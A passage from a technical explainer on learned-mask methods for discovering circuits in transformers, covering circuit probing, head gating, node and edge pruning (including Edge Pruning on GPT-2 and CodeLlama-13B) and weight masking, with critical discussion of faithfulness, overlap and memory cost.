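A subnetwork that does a task twice as well as the whole model is evidence of what part of the network can do when the rest is masked, but it isn't a circuit for the model's behaviour. Training favoured such a subnetwork because it optimised the mask for right answers rather than for matching the model's own output.

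### Circuit probing

Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, use circuit probing to look for a part of the model that computes one step of a task, rather than a part that can do the whole task, as in subnetwork probing. For example, to continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are", a model presumably has to determine that the subject is plural. The user proposes an intermediate variable, such as the subject's number, and circuit probing tests whether a given attention or MLP block computes it.

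The mask covers only the neurons of that block. The layers below run as usual, and the masked block produces a vector $v_i$ for each example *i*, the vector that it would add to the residual stream. If the remaining neurons compute the variable, examples with the same value should give similar vectors. Training therefore minimises a soft nearest neighbours loss. With $c_i$ for the variable's value in example *i*, and *b* examples in a batch, it is

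$$-\frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b}\frac{\sum_{j\neq i,\; c_j=c_i} e^{\cos(v_i,\,v_j)}}{\sum_{k\neq i} e^{\cos(v_i,\,v_k)}}$$

plus a penalty on the number of neurons kept. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones. The fraction is therefore the share of an example's total similarity that goes to examples with the same value. Take a batch of two singular and two plural sentences. If all four vectors are at right angles, each fraction is 1/3. If the singular vectors all point one way and the plural vectors the opposite way, each fraction is 0.79. Continuous sparsification makes the mask trainable.

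This loss doesn't include the model's final prediction, so the prediction can be used as a test. Lepori and colleagues evaluate a circuit in two steps. First, they take one output vector for each value of the variable and label every held-out example according to the nearest of these vectors. High accuracy means that the outputs group by the variable. Second, they invert the mask, which removes only the circuit from the model, and check whether the model's predictions get worse.

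One experiment used a single-layer transformer trained to compute $a^2 - b^2$ modulo 113 (the remainder after dividing by 113). The model could square both numbers and subtract, or compute the equivalent $(a+b)(a-b)$. Circuit probing of the attention block reached 99% accuracy for $a^2$ and for $-b^2$, but only 1% for $a+b$ and for $a-b$. For $a+b$ and $a-b$, the penalty turned off every switch, leaving an empty circuit. Removing the circuit for $a^2$ lowered the model's accuracy from 100% to 0.8%, about the level of guessing.

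The ablation is weaker evidence than the empty masks or a separate retraining test, because the circuit for $a^2$ contained 53% of the parameters and removing half of a block at random might do as much damage. In the retraining test, the model learned to compute $a^2$ faster than a new model did and $a + b$ more slowly, as expected if it already computed the squares.

A second model, trained on $a^2 + b$, shows that circuit probing can avoid a false positive from an ordinary probe. The model does not need $b^2$, yet a linear probe recovered it from the activations with 100% accuracy, because a probe that can identify *b* can map it to its square. Circuit probing reached 54.9%. A circuit that only identified *b* would give 50%, since two numbers share each square and the classifier has seen one of them. But removing the supposed circuit for $b^2$ still ruined the model's performance, so an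 ablation result is weak evidence unless the circuit has also passed the classification test.

The method can also show whether two tasks share a computation. Lepori and colleagues trained a model on two arithmetic tasks. Both used the variable *a*, but only the first used *b* and only the second used *c*. Removing the circuit for *a* reduced accuracy on both tasks to under 4%. The parts specific to *b* and *c* were only partly separate. Removing the part for *b* left accuracy at 3.2% on the first task and 28.1% on the second, while removing the part for *c* left it at 48% on the first and 4.8% on the second.

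Lepori and colleagues looked in GPT-2 Small for the circuit that works out whether a subject is singular or plural, and found it in the attention block of layer 6. Removing it made the model much worse at choosing between "is" and "are", including in sentences with more distracting nouns than the mask had seen in training. As a control, which the arithmetic experiment lacked, they removed five random sets of other neurons, each as large as the circuit, and this did no harm. They found no such circuit for subjects and verbs in GPT-2 Medium, but warn that failing to find a circuit doesn't prove that a model lacks the computation.

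### Gates on attention heads

A mask over attention heads has so few parameters that training it more than once takes little compute. *Causal Head Gating* (2025) trains one twice to sort heads by what they do for a task. It freezes the model, multiplies each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1, and trains the gates to improve next-token prediction. The training also favours open gates in one run and closed gates in the other.

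If a head's gate stays open even when pushed to close, the head is helping with the task, and the paper calls it facilitating. If the gate closes even when pushed to stay open, the head is interfering. If the gate moves whichever way it is pushed, the head is irrelevant. A single mask with a size penalty can't distinguish interfering heads from irrelevant ones, because it closes the gates of both. For IOI, where Wang and colleagues found heads that make the right name less likely, this loses information about the model.

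### Node pruning in weight-sparse transformers

Neuron masks on an ordinary language model tend to leave circuits too large for a person to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI addressed this by training small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was non-zero. They then used learned masks to find the circuits for 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it.

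Their nodes are as small as possible. The switches sit at four kinds of position, with a separate one for each number in the vector:

- after the normalisation step at the start of each attention and MLP block, where the block reads from the residual stream;
- after the query, key and value computations in each attention head;
- after the activation function in each MLP block;
- at the end of each block, just before it adds its result to the residual stream.

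Each switch applies at every token position and in every prompt. A removed node keeps a constant value, its average over the training data.

Each node's switch has a parameter limited to between −1 and 1, and its mask value is 1 if the parameter is positive and 0 otherwise. Training uses a straight-through estimator, with the slope of a sigmoid as the gradient. It adds no random noise, so a switch changes only when its parameter crosses zero. The limits keep the gradient large enough for a closed node to reopen. At a temperature of 1, where the tuning starts, the sigmoid's slope is 0.25 at the threshold and 0.20 at the limits.

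The loss is the cross-entropy on the right answer plus a small penalty for each node kept. After training, Gao and colleagues search for the fewest nodes that bring the task loss down to 0.15, or about 86% probability on the right answer. They also rescale and shift the circuit's final logits to correct its confidence, though they say they are unsure whether this is principled.

At every target loss, the learned masks gave much smaller circuits than keeping the nodes with the highest attribution scores. Gao and colleagues also tried a hard concrete mask and couldn't get it to do better than theirs. But tuning the masks took 256 pruning runs for each combination of model and task. They report that the first rounds gave poor circuits, so someone who trained a mask once with default settings might not see the same advantage.

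Circuits in the weight-sparse models were about 16 times smaller than circuits in ordinary models with the same pre-training loss. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early MLP block computes two numbers at the opening mark, one for whether the token is a quotation mark and one for whether it is single or double. A later attention head uses the first number to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string.

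The circuit for closing nested lists measures nesting depth by averaging a signal over all earlier tokens, so a long list should dilute the signal and cause the whole model to make mistakes. The unpruned model did make these mistakes, as did ordinary models of similar ability. This is better evidence for the circuit than a low task loss, because the mask was not trained on such lists.

Other circuits from the same procedure are less trustworthy. A replication on short English sentences, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, also found that sparse models usually have smaller circuits. In one of its circuits for matching "he" or "she" to a name, the mask kept value nodes of an attention head but no query or key nodes. The head therefore attended equally to every token, whereas in the full model it attended mainly to the name. The circuit still gave the right pronoun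 because those value nodes were nearly inactive except on names. This can happen because the nodes are very small, so the mask can keep one part of a head's computation and drop the part that normally determines where the head attends.

Fine masks also vary somewhat from run to run. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) uses similar clamped switches on a vision transformer, with 6,180 nodes in each of its 12 blocks. Two identical runs disagreed on about 3% of the nodes, or more than 2,000, because of small numerical differences on the GPU. This matters little for a rough count but could matter a great deal when explaining a small circuit node by node.

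### Masking blocks, heads and neurons together

The previous methods choose one size of unit in advance. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* puts hard concrete switches on whole attention and MLP blocks, on heads and on neurons, and trains all the switches at once. In GPT-2 Small, this takes 55,465 switches. Masking the connections between so many nodes would take far more computation, since the nodes form about 1.5 billion pairs.

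Removed nodes take their activations from a counterfactual prompt. The loss combines the KL divergence from the full model, a term that penalizes the gap between the right and wrong answers' logits when it falls below a minimum, and a size penalty. The method rescales the size penalty for each kind of unit so that the 36,864 hidden MLP neurons don't outweigh the 12 MLP blocks. After training, the method keeps each node whose switch is more likely than not to be non-zero, then removes everything inside a removed block or head.

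The paper tests this on IOI, on Greater-Than and on a task about gendered pronouns, where "So Evan is a really great friend, isn't" should continue with "he". The last two columns compare its circuits with those from Edge Pruning, using KL divergence as the measure of faithfulness, so lower is better:

| Task | Heads removed | MLP blocks removed | Hidden MLP neurons removed | KL, node masks | KL, Edge Pruning |
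|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 76% | 50% | 74% | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| Gendered pronouns | 78% | 75% | 91% | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| Greater-Than | 94% | 50% | 91% | 0.05 | 0.04 |

Edge Pruning removed no MLP blocks or neurons on any of these tasks, which the paper presents as a weakness. The comparison favours node masks, because Edge Pruning has no switches on neurons and a block counts as removed only if it has lost all its connections. The node circuits are smaller, but on two of the three tasks their outputs are much further from the full model's than Edge Pruning's are. This difference doesn't show up in accuracy, which on IOI is 95.8% for the node circuit and 95.2% for Edge Pruning.

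The IOI circuit keeps 34 heads, but none are in layer 8, where Wang and colleagues found two of the four heads that steer the name movers away from "John". Either other heads compensate for the missing ones, or the masked circuit does the task somewhat differently. The high KL divergence is consistent with both explanations.

However, node masks take little time and memory to train. On GPT-2 Small, training took under 6 minutes and 6.3 GB of GPU memory, compared with 46 minutes and 33.4 GB for Edge Pruning. The method also ran on a single 40 GB GPU for Llama 3.1-8B, which is about 65 times larger. On the smaller Llama 3.2-1B, the IOI circuit kept 58 of 512 heads, and five runs with different random seeds gave highly consistent results. Most of the heads kept in the last two layers attended to the indirect object, and several of them raised its score, much like the name movers in GPT-2 Small.

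### Connections between the kept nodes

A node mask can't show which connections between the kept components matter. Suppose it keeps a steering head in layer 7, an MLP block in layer 8 and a name mover in layer 9. The head may influence the name mover directly, or the MLP block may first transform the head's output into a form the name mover can use. The mask is the same for both mechanisms. A kept component also passes its whole output to every later component in the circuit, including those that don't need it.

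Weight-sparse models partly avoid this problem because most pairs of nodes have no weight between them. Once the mask has chosen the nodes, researchers can read the few remaining connections from the weights. Even so, Gao and colleagues write that pruning edges directly would be ideal. In an ordinary transformer, the weights don't narrow down the connections this way, and the mask doesn't show which ones are useful.

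To estimate how many of these links are unnecessary, *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* also trained a second mask on the edges between the nodes left in its finished circuits. For IOI, the share of the model's edges in the circuit fell from 6.6% to 2.9%, and accuracy fell from 98.4% to 96.1%. For gendered pronouns, the share fell from 4.8% to 1.2%, while accuracy rose from 93.4% to 97.6%. More than half of the edges in the IOI circuit and three quarters of those in the pronoun circuit had been included only because the nodes at both ends were.

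## Masking the connections between components

Edge Pruning, by Bhaskar and colleagues, gives every connection its own mask, so a circuit can keep one of a component's connections without keeping the others. The masks follow the hard concrete distribution, and removed connections carry their counterfactual activations. Masking connections is harder than masking nodes because a standard transformer has no place to turn off a single connection.

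### The disentangled residual stream

In a standard transformer, all components read from the same residual stream, which is a running sum of the outputs of earlier components. Suppose a head in layer 7 sends its output to both an MLP block in layer 8 and a head in layer 9, and the circuit should keep only the connection to the layer 9 head. The layer 9 head then needs the layer 7 head's output from the original prompt, while the MLP block needs its output from the counterfactual prompt. A single sum can't provide both, and it doesn't show which part came from which component.

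Edge Pruning therefore stores the outputs in a list instead of adding them together in advance, and keeps a second list of the outputs from the counterfactual prompt. Just before each component runs, it computes a separate sum for that component. If every switch is open, each sum equals the ordinary residual stream, and the model computes exactly what it did before.

This list is called a disentangled residual stream. The name comes from *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023), in which Friedman, Wettig and Chen trained small transformers that a program could convert into readable Python code. The layers of these transformers appended each output to the stream instead of adding it, so every output had its own block of coordinates and the stream got wider with every layer. The components learned to read from this stream during training. The idea came from Tracr, a compiler that turns written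 programs into transformer weights. Edge Pruning instead starts from a trained model, so it has to sum the stored outputs into a vector of the usual width before a component can read them.

In Princeton NLP's *Edge Pruning* code, the hidden state has an extra dimension for the node, alongside the usual prompt, token position and hidden size. As in ACDC, each attention head has separate query, key and value inputs. A layer of GPT-2 Small therefore needs 37 sums, three for each of its 12 heads and one for its MLP block, and each sum has to be normalised separately. The links from a head's query, key and value to the rest of the head have no switches, because removing one of these links would have the same effect as removing all the edges into that query, key or value.

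### Blending the two prompts

With $z_{ji}$ as the mask value of the edge from *j* to *i* and $\tilde{y}_j$ as the stored counterfactual output of *j*, component *i* receives the input $x_i$ and computes its output from it:

$$x_i = \sum_{j<i} \big( z_{ji}\, y_j + (1 - z_{ji})\, \tilde{y}_j \big), \qquad y_i = f_i(x_i)$$

Here $f_i$ includes the normalisation step.

As an example, take a component with two incoming edges, from heads A and B, and let each output have only two numbers:

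| Head | Output on original prompt | Output on counterfactual prompt | Mask value | Blended output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | (0, 1) | 0.9 | (1.8, 1) |
| B | (1, 3) | (1, −1) | 0.25 | (1, 0) |

The component's input is the sum of the blended outputs, (2.8, 1). It would be (3, 4) if both masks were 1, and (1, 0) if both were 0. If the masks round to 1 and 0 after training, the component's input in the final circuit is (3, 0). Another component can have its own mask values for the same two heads. If it keeps B and removes A, its input is (0, 1) + (1, 3) = (1, 4).

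The gradient for a mask value follows directly from the sum:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_{ji}} = (y_j - \tilde{y}_j) \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}$$

The gradient is the difference between the two versions of the output, multiplied by the sensitivity of the loss to the component's input. In a real run, the program also sums this over token positions and prompts. If the sensitivity in the example is (−0.5, 0.1), the gradient is −1 for A and 0.4 for B, so training opens A further and closes B. Edge attribution patching computes the same kind of product only once, on the intact model, while Edge Pruning recomputes it at every step for the current partly masked model.

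One training step goes as follows:

1. Run the frozen model on the counterfactual prompts and store every component's output.
2. Run the frozen model on the original prompts and store its next-token probabilities.
3. Draw a value for every switch and run the masked model on the original prompts, blending the inputs as above.
4. Compute the KL divergence between the frozen model's probabilities and the masked model's, and add a term that pushes the share of removed edges towards a target.
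5. Update the switches and leave the model's weights alone.

The paper's hard concrete formula differs slightly from the usual one. It multiplies the noise by 2/3 and leaves the trainable parameter unchanged, whereas the usual version divides both by the temperature. With the paper's formula, a switch whose parameter is 0 is exactly 0 in only 3% of draws, compared with 17% under the usual formula. Either version can work in a reimplementation, but the size penalty has to use the same formula as the sampling.

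### Node masks alongside the edge masks

Bhaskar and colleagues first trained edge masks alone and found that the runs had trouble reaching high sparsity. They added a second set of switches, one for each component, which determines whether the component sends out anything from the original prompt. An edge is open only if both its own switch and the switch of the component it comes from are open:

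$$\tilde{z}_{ji} = z_{ji} \times z_j$$

This product replaces $z_{ji}$ in the blending equation. If an edge's own mask value is 0.9 and its source's is 0.5, the edge carries 45% of its original activation.

A head in the first layer of GPT-2 Small has 409 outgoing edges. With edge masks alone, training has to close all 409 switches to remove the head from the circuit, and each switch gets only a small, noisy gradient. A node switch can remove all the edges at once. By the chain rule, its gradient from the behaviour loss is the sum of the gradients of all the outgoing edges, each weighted by that edge's mask value. The node switch therefore responds to the head's overall usefulness, while the edge switches determine which of the remaining components receive the head's output.

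The paper isn't consistent about whether node masks should have a separate size penalty. The method as described penalizes only edge masks, on the grounds that node masks can only remove more edges. But the GPT-2 settings include a target of removing about 70% of nodes, and the code has an option for a node loss. For CodeLlama, Bhaskar and colleagues added a separate node penalty because trials on a small Llama model had reached higher sparsity with one. Including a node penalty seems safer.

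### The recipe for GPT-2 Small

The standard run takes 3,000 steps with the Adam optimiser and a batch of 32 prompt pairs, each padded to 64 tokens. The learning rate is 0.8 for both kinds of mask, which would be far too high for training a network's weights, but each switch in a mask has to move a long way. Adam changes a parameter by roughly the learning rate at each step, so a switch can go from firmly closed to firmly open in about six steps. The sparsity target rises from zero over the first 2,500 steps, leaving 500 for the circuit to settle. Bhaskar and colleagues turned off dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network, because it made the optimisation noisy. At the end, a threshold turns the mask values into zeros and ones.

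A run takes about 45 minutes on one A100 or H100 GPU with 80 GB of memory. It needs only 200 training prompts for IOI, written from 30 templates, and 150 for Greater-Than. The 3,000 steps use 96,000 prompt pairs, so each IOI prompt appears about 480 times. With these 200 prompts, a circuit at 96.6% sparsity had a KL divergence of 0.25 from the full model on separate test prompts. Using 100,000 training prompts for the same number of steps reduced the divergence to 0.20 and took about 10% longer.

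To use the method on a new task, users write a file of paired prompts and mark the part the model should predict. An arithmetic example in the code's documentation pairs the original "1 + 2 = 3" with the counterfactual "1 + 4 = 5".

Because each edge has an independent switch, the kept edges don't have to join up. Training may keep an edge into a component whose outgoing edges are all removed. Later components then receive only that component's stored counterfactual output, so the edge has no effect. Training may also keep an edge from a component that receives only counterfactual inputs, which makes its output identical to its counterfactual output. An edge therefore affects the result only if it lies on an unbroken path of kept edges from the embedding to the final output. When *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* counted the components in Edge Pruning's circuits,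 it first searched backwards from the output to discard disconnected edges. It makes sense to do the same before reporting a circuit's size or interpreting it.

### Recovering programs with known circuits

No one knows the complete correct circuit for a task in GPT-2, so Bhaskar and colleagues also tested Edge Pruning on two models made with Tracr. Tracr builds a model's weights from a written program, so the connections the program uses are known in advance. One program, xproportion, outputs the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x, and compiles to a two-layer transformer. The other reverses a list and compiles to three layers. Edge Pruning recovered both circuits with no missing or extra edges, in under five minutes each.

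So the method can find the right circuit on a small problem that has one, but the test is easier than real use. Tracr models are tiny, and each component writes to its own part of the residual stream, so they lack the overlap and redundancy of a trained language model. The test also replaced the values on removed edges with zeros, so it didn't involve counterfactual prompts.

The two programs also needed different settings. The run for xproportion took 720 steps with a mask learning rate of 1. For the list-reversing program, Bhaskar and colleagues found it easy to make the sparsity pressure too weak or too strong, and ended up using 6,000 steps and a learning rate of 0.03. Someone working on an ordinary language model has no known circuit to check the settings against.

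### Two circuits in CodeLlama-13B

Bhaskar and colleagues then applied Edge Pruning to the instruction-tuned version of CodeLlama-13B, a code model from 2023 with over 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2 Small. The task was to evaluate logical expressions such as "((not not True) and False) or True". They generated 3,840 expressions for training and 3,070 for testing, each with three to six literals (occurrences of "True" or "False").

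They used the task to compare instruction prompts, which contain an instruction to evaluate the expression, with few-shot prompts, which contain three solved examples and no instruction. If the model uses the same mechanism in both cases, circuits trained separately on the two kinds of prompt should overlap, and each should work on the other's prompts. In the table of results, "agreement" is the share of test prompts on which the circuit gives the same answer as the full model.

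| Circuit | Edges | Accuracy, instruction | Accuracy, few-shot | Agreement, instruction | Agreement, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.00% | 89.25% | 100% | 100% |
| Instruction circuit | 1,041 | 79.25% | 74.50% | 90.00% | 79.00% |
| Few-shot circuit | 1,464 | 75.75% | 87.25% | 84.50% | 91.25% |
| Edges in both | 653 | 72.50% | 68.25% | 79.75% | 72.50% |

Each circuit comes within three percentage points of the full model's accuracy on its own kind of prompt, with less than 0.04% of the edges. However, the instruction circuit gives a different answer from the model on 10% of prompts, although its accuracy is only 2.75 points lower. If all answers are "True" or "False", the circuit must be wrong on about 6.4% of prompts where the model is right, and right on about 3.6% where the model is wrong. These differences partly cancel out in the accuracy figure, but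 they are all failures to reproduce the model's behaviour.

The edge counts for CodeLlama-13B probably also leave out the edges that come from the embedding. By the counting rule used for GPT-2, a model with 40 layers of 40 heads, like CodeLlama-13B, has 3,877,661 edges. The table's total is 4,841 lower, which is exactly the number of edges from the embedding. The code has an option that keeps all of these edges permanently open. If the CodeLlama runs used it, every component in these circuits also receives the original prompt's embedding directly, and the circuits have several times more connections than the table shows.

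The two circuits share 653 edges, or 63% of the smaller circuit. Two random sets of edges of these sizes would share less than one on average, so the overlap isn't due to chance. The cross-tests support this, since each circuit gets about 75% accuracy on the other kind of prompt, where random guessing would give 50%. The shared edges alone get 72.5% on instruction prompts.

Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that one mechanism explains much, but not all, of the performance in both settings. Adding the few-shot circuit's other 811 edges to the shared ones raises accuracy on few-shot prompts from 68.25% to 87.25%, so a large part of what the model does with the solved examples depends on edges that the instruction circuit lacks.

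It's harder to tell how much of the difference between the circuits comes from the prompts. The two circuits share 35% of their combined edges, whereas GPT-2 circuits trained on the same task from different random starts typically share 50% to 70%. This suggests a real difference between the two kinds of prompt, but the proper comparison would be with a second CodeLlama run on the same prompts.

In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025) trained a 2.4-million-parameter transformer to predict several number sequences that kept interrupting one another. A label marked which sequence was about to resume. The model has to use the label to predict the first value after it, but for the second value it can work out the sequence from the value it has just seen. Edge Pruning found circuits for the two predictions that did not overlap at all.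 The model also learned to predict the second value much earlier in training than the first, which supports the view that the two predictions use separate mechanisms. Without that kind of evidence, two non-overlapping circuits could be two of several possible circuits for one mechanism.

### How much of the CodeLlama circuit is understood

Bhaskar and colleagues could explain only a small part of the few-shot circuit, a connected pair of attention heads. In an expression such as "True and False", head 16 in layer 8 attends from the operator "and" to the token before it, "True". Head 24 in layer 10 attends from "False" back to "and", and its value input is connected to the first head's output. So the first head can bring information about "True" to the position of "and", and the second can carry it on to the position of "False", where all the information needed to evaluate the expression is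 then available.

The same attention pattern appears when the first operand is a whole bracketed expression. In "((True or False) and True) or False", the first head attends from the last "or" to the closing bracket before it. But the model may not have computed the bracket's value by layer 8. Bhaskar and colleagues conjecture that it proceeds with a guess and checks it in later layers, which would let it process several levels of nesting at once. They haven't tested this by changing the heads' activations, so even the explanation of this pair of heads is based mainly on where they attend and how they are connected.

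The rest of the circuit remains unexplained, including how it handles "not", how it combines partial results into a final answer, and what the few-shot circuit's additional connections do. The mask narrows 3.87 million connections to about a thousand, but it only shows that these connections matter. To find out what information passes through each one, researchers still have to study the components at both ends, which is a lot of work to do by hand for a thousand connections.

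A circuit small enough to read may no longer do its task well. Most of the GPT-2 circuits were too large to draw, so Bhaskar and colleagues drew some of the sparsest ones they had found for Greater-Than and gendered pronouns. The pronoun circuit has 99.79% sparsity, which leaves about 70 edges, and it chooses the right pronoun only 55% of the time, not much better than chance.

### Memory cost and later improvements

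The masks take up little memory, and most of it goes to activations. CodeLlama's 3.87 million mask values fit in about 15 MB. A model with *L* layers and *H* heads per layer has to store *L*(*H* + 1) + 1 outputs for every token, whereas an ordinary forward pass can keep one running sum. For GPT-2 Small, that is 157 outputs of 768 numbers each, or about 1 GB for a batch of 32 prompts with 64 tokens at 32-bit precision. The counterfactual outputs take another gigabyte, and the separate inputs for the model's 445 reading points add 2.8 GB. Backpropagation also needs many of the intermediate results, and peak use in practice was 33.4 GB.

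The stored list grows in proportion to the number of components and the width of the model, but the number of edges grows with the square of the number of heads. The multiplier is roughly 1.5 because each head has three inputs and can receive edges only from earlier layers. CodeLlama-13B has 11 times as many heads as GPT-2 Small and 119 times as many edges. Blending also adds computation. In CodeLlama-13B, which has a hidden size of 5,120, applying one mask value per edge takes about 20 billion multiplications per token, while running the model itself takes roughly 13 billion.

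Each CodeLlama run took 6,000 steps and used 32 H100 GPUs for about 35 hours. That is about 1,120 GPU-hours, about 1,500 times as many as a GPT-2 run. Each run also needed 600 GB of CPU memory. Bhaskar and colleagues split the model across the GPUs, used 16-bit numbers and a batch size of 1, and recomputed some activations during backpropagation instead of storing them.

DiscoGP, which trains masks on weights and edges together, saves memory by replacing removed edges with zeros, so it doesn't need the counterfactual list. On GPT-2 Small, *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* measured a peak of 17.6 GB for DiscoGP, about half of Edge Pruning's. However, zeros are a cruder replacement for the removed parts. The same paper also saves memory by training node masks first and edge masks afterwards, because the second stage has far fewer components to connect. But the second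 stage can't restore a connection if the first has removed the component at either end.

*Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* reduces the number of edges in advance by letting the query, key and value inputs of each head read only from the two most recent layers. MLP blocks can still read from all earlier layers. The paper does this because neither the speech model HuBERT nor Llama 3.2-1B fitted on a 24 GB GPU with DiscoGP's edge masks switched on. For a model with GPT-2 Small's 12 layers of 12 heads, the restriction reduces the number of edge masks from 32,491 to 12,403. The saving increases with depth, because the number of edges into attention heads grows in proportion to the number of layers instead of its square.

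The paper reports that this mostly preserves performance, but the results vary by task. HuBERT's circuit for recognising spoken keywords went from 91.4% to 91.1% accuracy, while its circuit for classifying consonants fell from 79.4% to 71.3%. For Wav2Vec 2.0, another speech model, accuracy on consonants rose from 81.2% to 83.6%. When the MLP blocks lost their long-range connections too, HuBERT's accuracy on consonants fell to 8.3%. The restricted search can't find a direct connection from an early head to a much later one, even if the model uses it, so the paper's claim that the change doesn't affect which circuits the method discovers can't be true in general.

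Another approach, from *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (Gu, Nair and colleagues, 2025), shortens training by scoring all the edges with edge attribution patching and using the scores to set the switches' starting values. On IOI with GPT-2 Small at about 94% sparsity, this reduced the running time from 2,921 to 1,579 seconds and left the KL divergence practically unchanged, at 0.188 instead of 0.190. Attribution tends to underrate edges that matter only in combination, so Gu and colleagues set a lenient threshold for passing edges on to training. The final circuit kept all four of the heads that steer the name movers away from the repeated name, some of which attribution alone missed at high sparsity. They tested only this one model and task, and they hadn't tuned the threshold. The method also doesn't shrink the stored lists, so it doesn't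 make large models easier to fit in memory.

Applying Edge Pruning to a new architecture also requires rewriting the model's forward pass around the disentangled stream. Princeton NLP provides versions for GPT-2, Llama-type models and Tracr models. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) used the GPT-2 version on IOI with 13,000 prompts. It left Edge Pruning out of its tests on a small model that completes Python docstrings because the code doesn't support models without MLP blocks.

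## Masking individual weights

A weight mask has a separate switch for every entry in the network's weight matrices. GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges but about 85 million weights in its attention and MLP blocks, so a weight mask needs about 2,600 times as many switches as an edge mask. However, it can separate computations that pass through the same component. Csordás and colleagues compare neurons to wires, because two computations can run through the same neurons while using different weights. A neuron mask can't separate such computations.

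Nobody can read the result as a graph, because even one per cent of GPT-2 Small's weights is 850,000 numbers, and knowing that one of them matters gives little idea of what it does. Researchers therefore use weight masks mainly to find where a network stores something, such as a subtask, a fact, a memorised passage or a skill from fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task).

A removed weight cannot be replaced with its value from a counterfactual prompt, because weights have the same value on every prompt. Most methods replace it with zero. If an earlier version of the model exists, a method can instead restore the weight's earlier value, and the mask then selects changes to the weights.

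### Reuse of weights across subtasks

Csordás and colleagues wanted to know whether a network that needs the same operation twice learns it once and reuses it. They trained small networks to compute *a* + *b* and *c* + *d*, both modulo 100, with separate input and output units for each sum. Then they froze the weights and trained one mask for each sum. They also inverted each mask, which removes exactly the weights that it had kept. The results for the *a* + *b* mask were:

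| Network | Sum tested | Only the mask's weights | All the other weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | *a* + *b* | 100% | 20% |
| Feedforward | *c* + *d* | 1% | 94% |
| LSTM | *a* + *b* | 100% | 2% |
| LSTM | *c* + *d* | 1% | 100% |

Without the weights for *a* + *b*, both networks could still compute *c* + *d* almost perfectly, whereas guessing gives 1% accuracy. They had therefore learned addition twice. The LSTM, a network that processes its input over several steps, could have used one adder on each pair in turn, but it didn't do so even when the researchers fed it the pairs one after the other.

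Csordás and colleagues also tried the reverse case, with two different operations (addition and multiplication) on the same input and output units. The masks overlapped most in the first and last layers and less in between. Sharing therefore seems to depend more on where the data enters and leaves than on how similar the operations are. They suggest that routing is the obstacle to reuse. To reuse an adder, a network has to bring different inputs to it in the same format, and learn to do so with the same weights that transform the data.

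Another experiment used SCAN, a dataset of commands such as "jump twice", which the network translates into "JUMP JUMP". The researchers trained networks on every kind of command, then trained a mask on a subset that includes "jump" but never combines it with other words. If a network applied one rule for "twice" to all verbs, the mask should keep that rule, because the subset still combines "twice" with other verbs. But the masked networks did much worse on the missing combinations, and in the LSTM the mask had removed almost half of the output weights for "JUMP".

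Csordás and colleagues conclude that the networks used separate weights for particular combinations. That is plausible, but a network with a general rule and a shortcut for the simple commands that uses fewer weights could give the same result, because the size penalty favours the shortcut.

Their test on image classifiers gave a similar result. A mask trained on nine of ten classes removed weights that the tenth class needed but did little harm to the other nine. When "airplane" was left out, the masked classifier labelled planes as birds or ships, which also tend to appear against a blue background.

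### Sufficient weights and necessary weights

The two accuracy columns in the addition table measure sufficiency and necessity. A set of weights is sufficient for a behaviour if the network still shows the behaviour with only those weights, and necessary if the network loses the behaviour without them. The LSTM's *a* + *b* weights were both sufficient and necessary. The feedforward network still got 20% without its *a* + *b* weights, so some of its ability depended on other weights.

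A mask trained to find a set of weights sufficient for a behavior won't necessarily find a set whose removal destroys it, or vice versa. Suppose a network can recall a fact if and only if it has weight C and at least one of weights A and B. The smallest sufficient sets are {A, C} and {B, C}, but the smallest set whose removal destroys the fact is {C}. If C also supports ordinary language, and the mask must leave ordinary language intact, then the mask has to remove {A, B} instead, which can't produce the fact by itself.

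Each of these is correct for a different training objective. A mask trained for sufficiency needs only one of A and B. It must also include C, so removing its weights from the model will damage other abilities too. DiscoGP's loss optimizes for both properties by also training the complement to fail.

### Weight and edge circuits in speech models

*Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* applied DiscoGP to HuBERT and Wav2Vec 2.0. These speech models produce vectors instead of predicting words, so the paper added a one-layer classifier on top. Across six tasks, including recognising vowels, keywords and emotions, the circuits kept 0.6% to 7.6% of the weights and 0.3% to 7% of the edges.

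Many of these circuits did better than the whole model. On consonants, Wav2Vec 2.0 with a trained classifier scored 48.1%, and fine-tuning its top two layers raised this to 75.7%. The circuit scored 81.2% with 3.9% of the weights and 0.9% of the edges. It scored about the same with a fixed random classifier, so its accuracy didn't depend on training the classifier. The paper suggests that the mask's many extra trainable values let the model adapt somewhat to the task, much as fine-tuning does.

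A circuit that scores 33 points higher than the model is weak evidence about how the model itself does the task, as are Kumon and Yanaka's translation subnetworks. Even masks on a randomly initialised network reached 57.6%. On keywords, HuBERT's circuit scored 91.4%, below the full model's 97.8%.

### Facts

Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models*, looked for the weights necessary for recalling particular facts. The facts were simple relations, such as "A house is a building", and the model had to predict the last word. Each target set contained 11 to 19 facts from WordNet, a database of word meanings, or 36 to 40 from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge. The researchers put switches on the weights in the upper half of GPT-2's layers and trained the switches using the straight-through Gumbel-sigmoid.

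Write $p_{\text{full}}$ for the original model's predictions and $p_{\text{rest}}$ for its predictions without the chosen weights. The loss is

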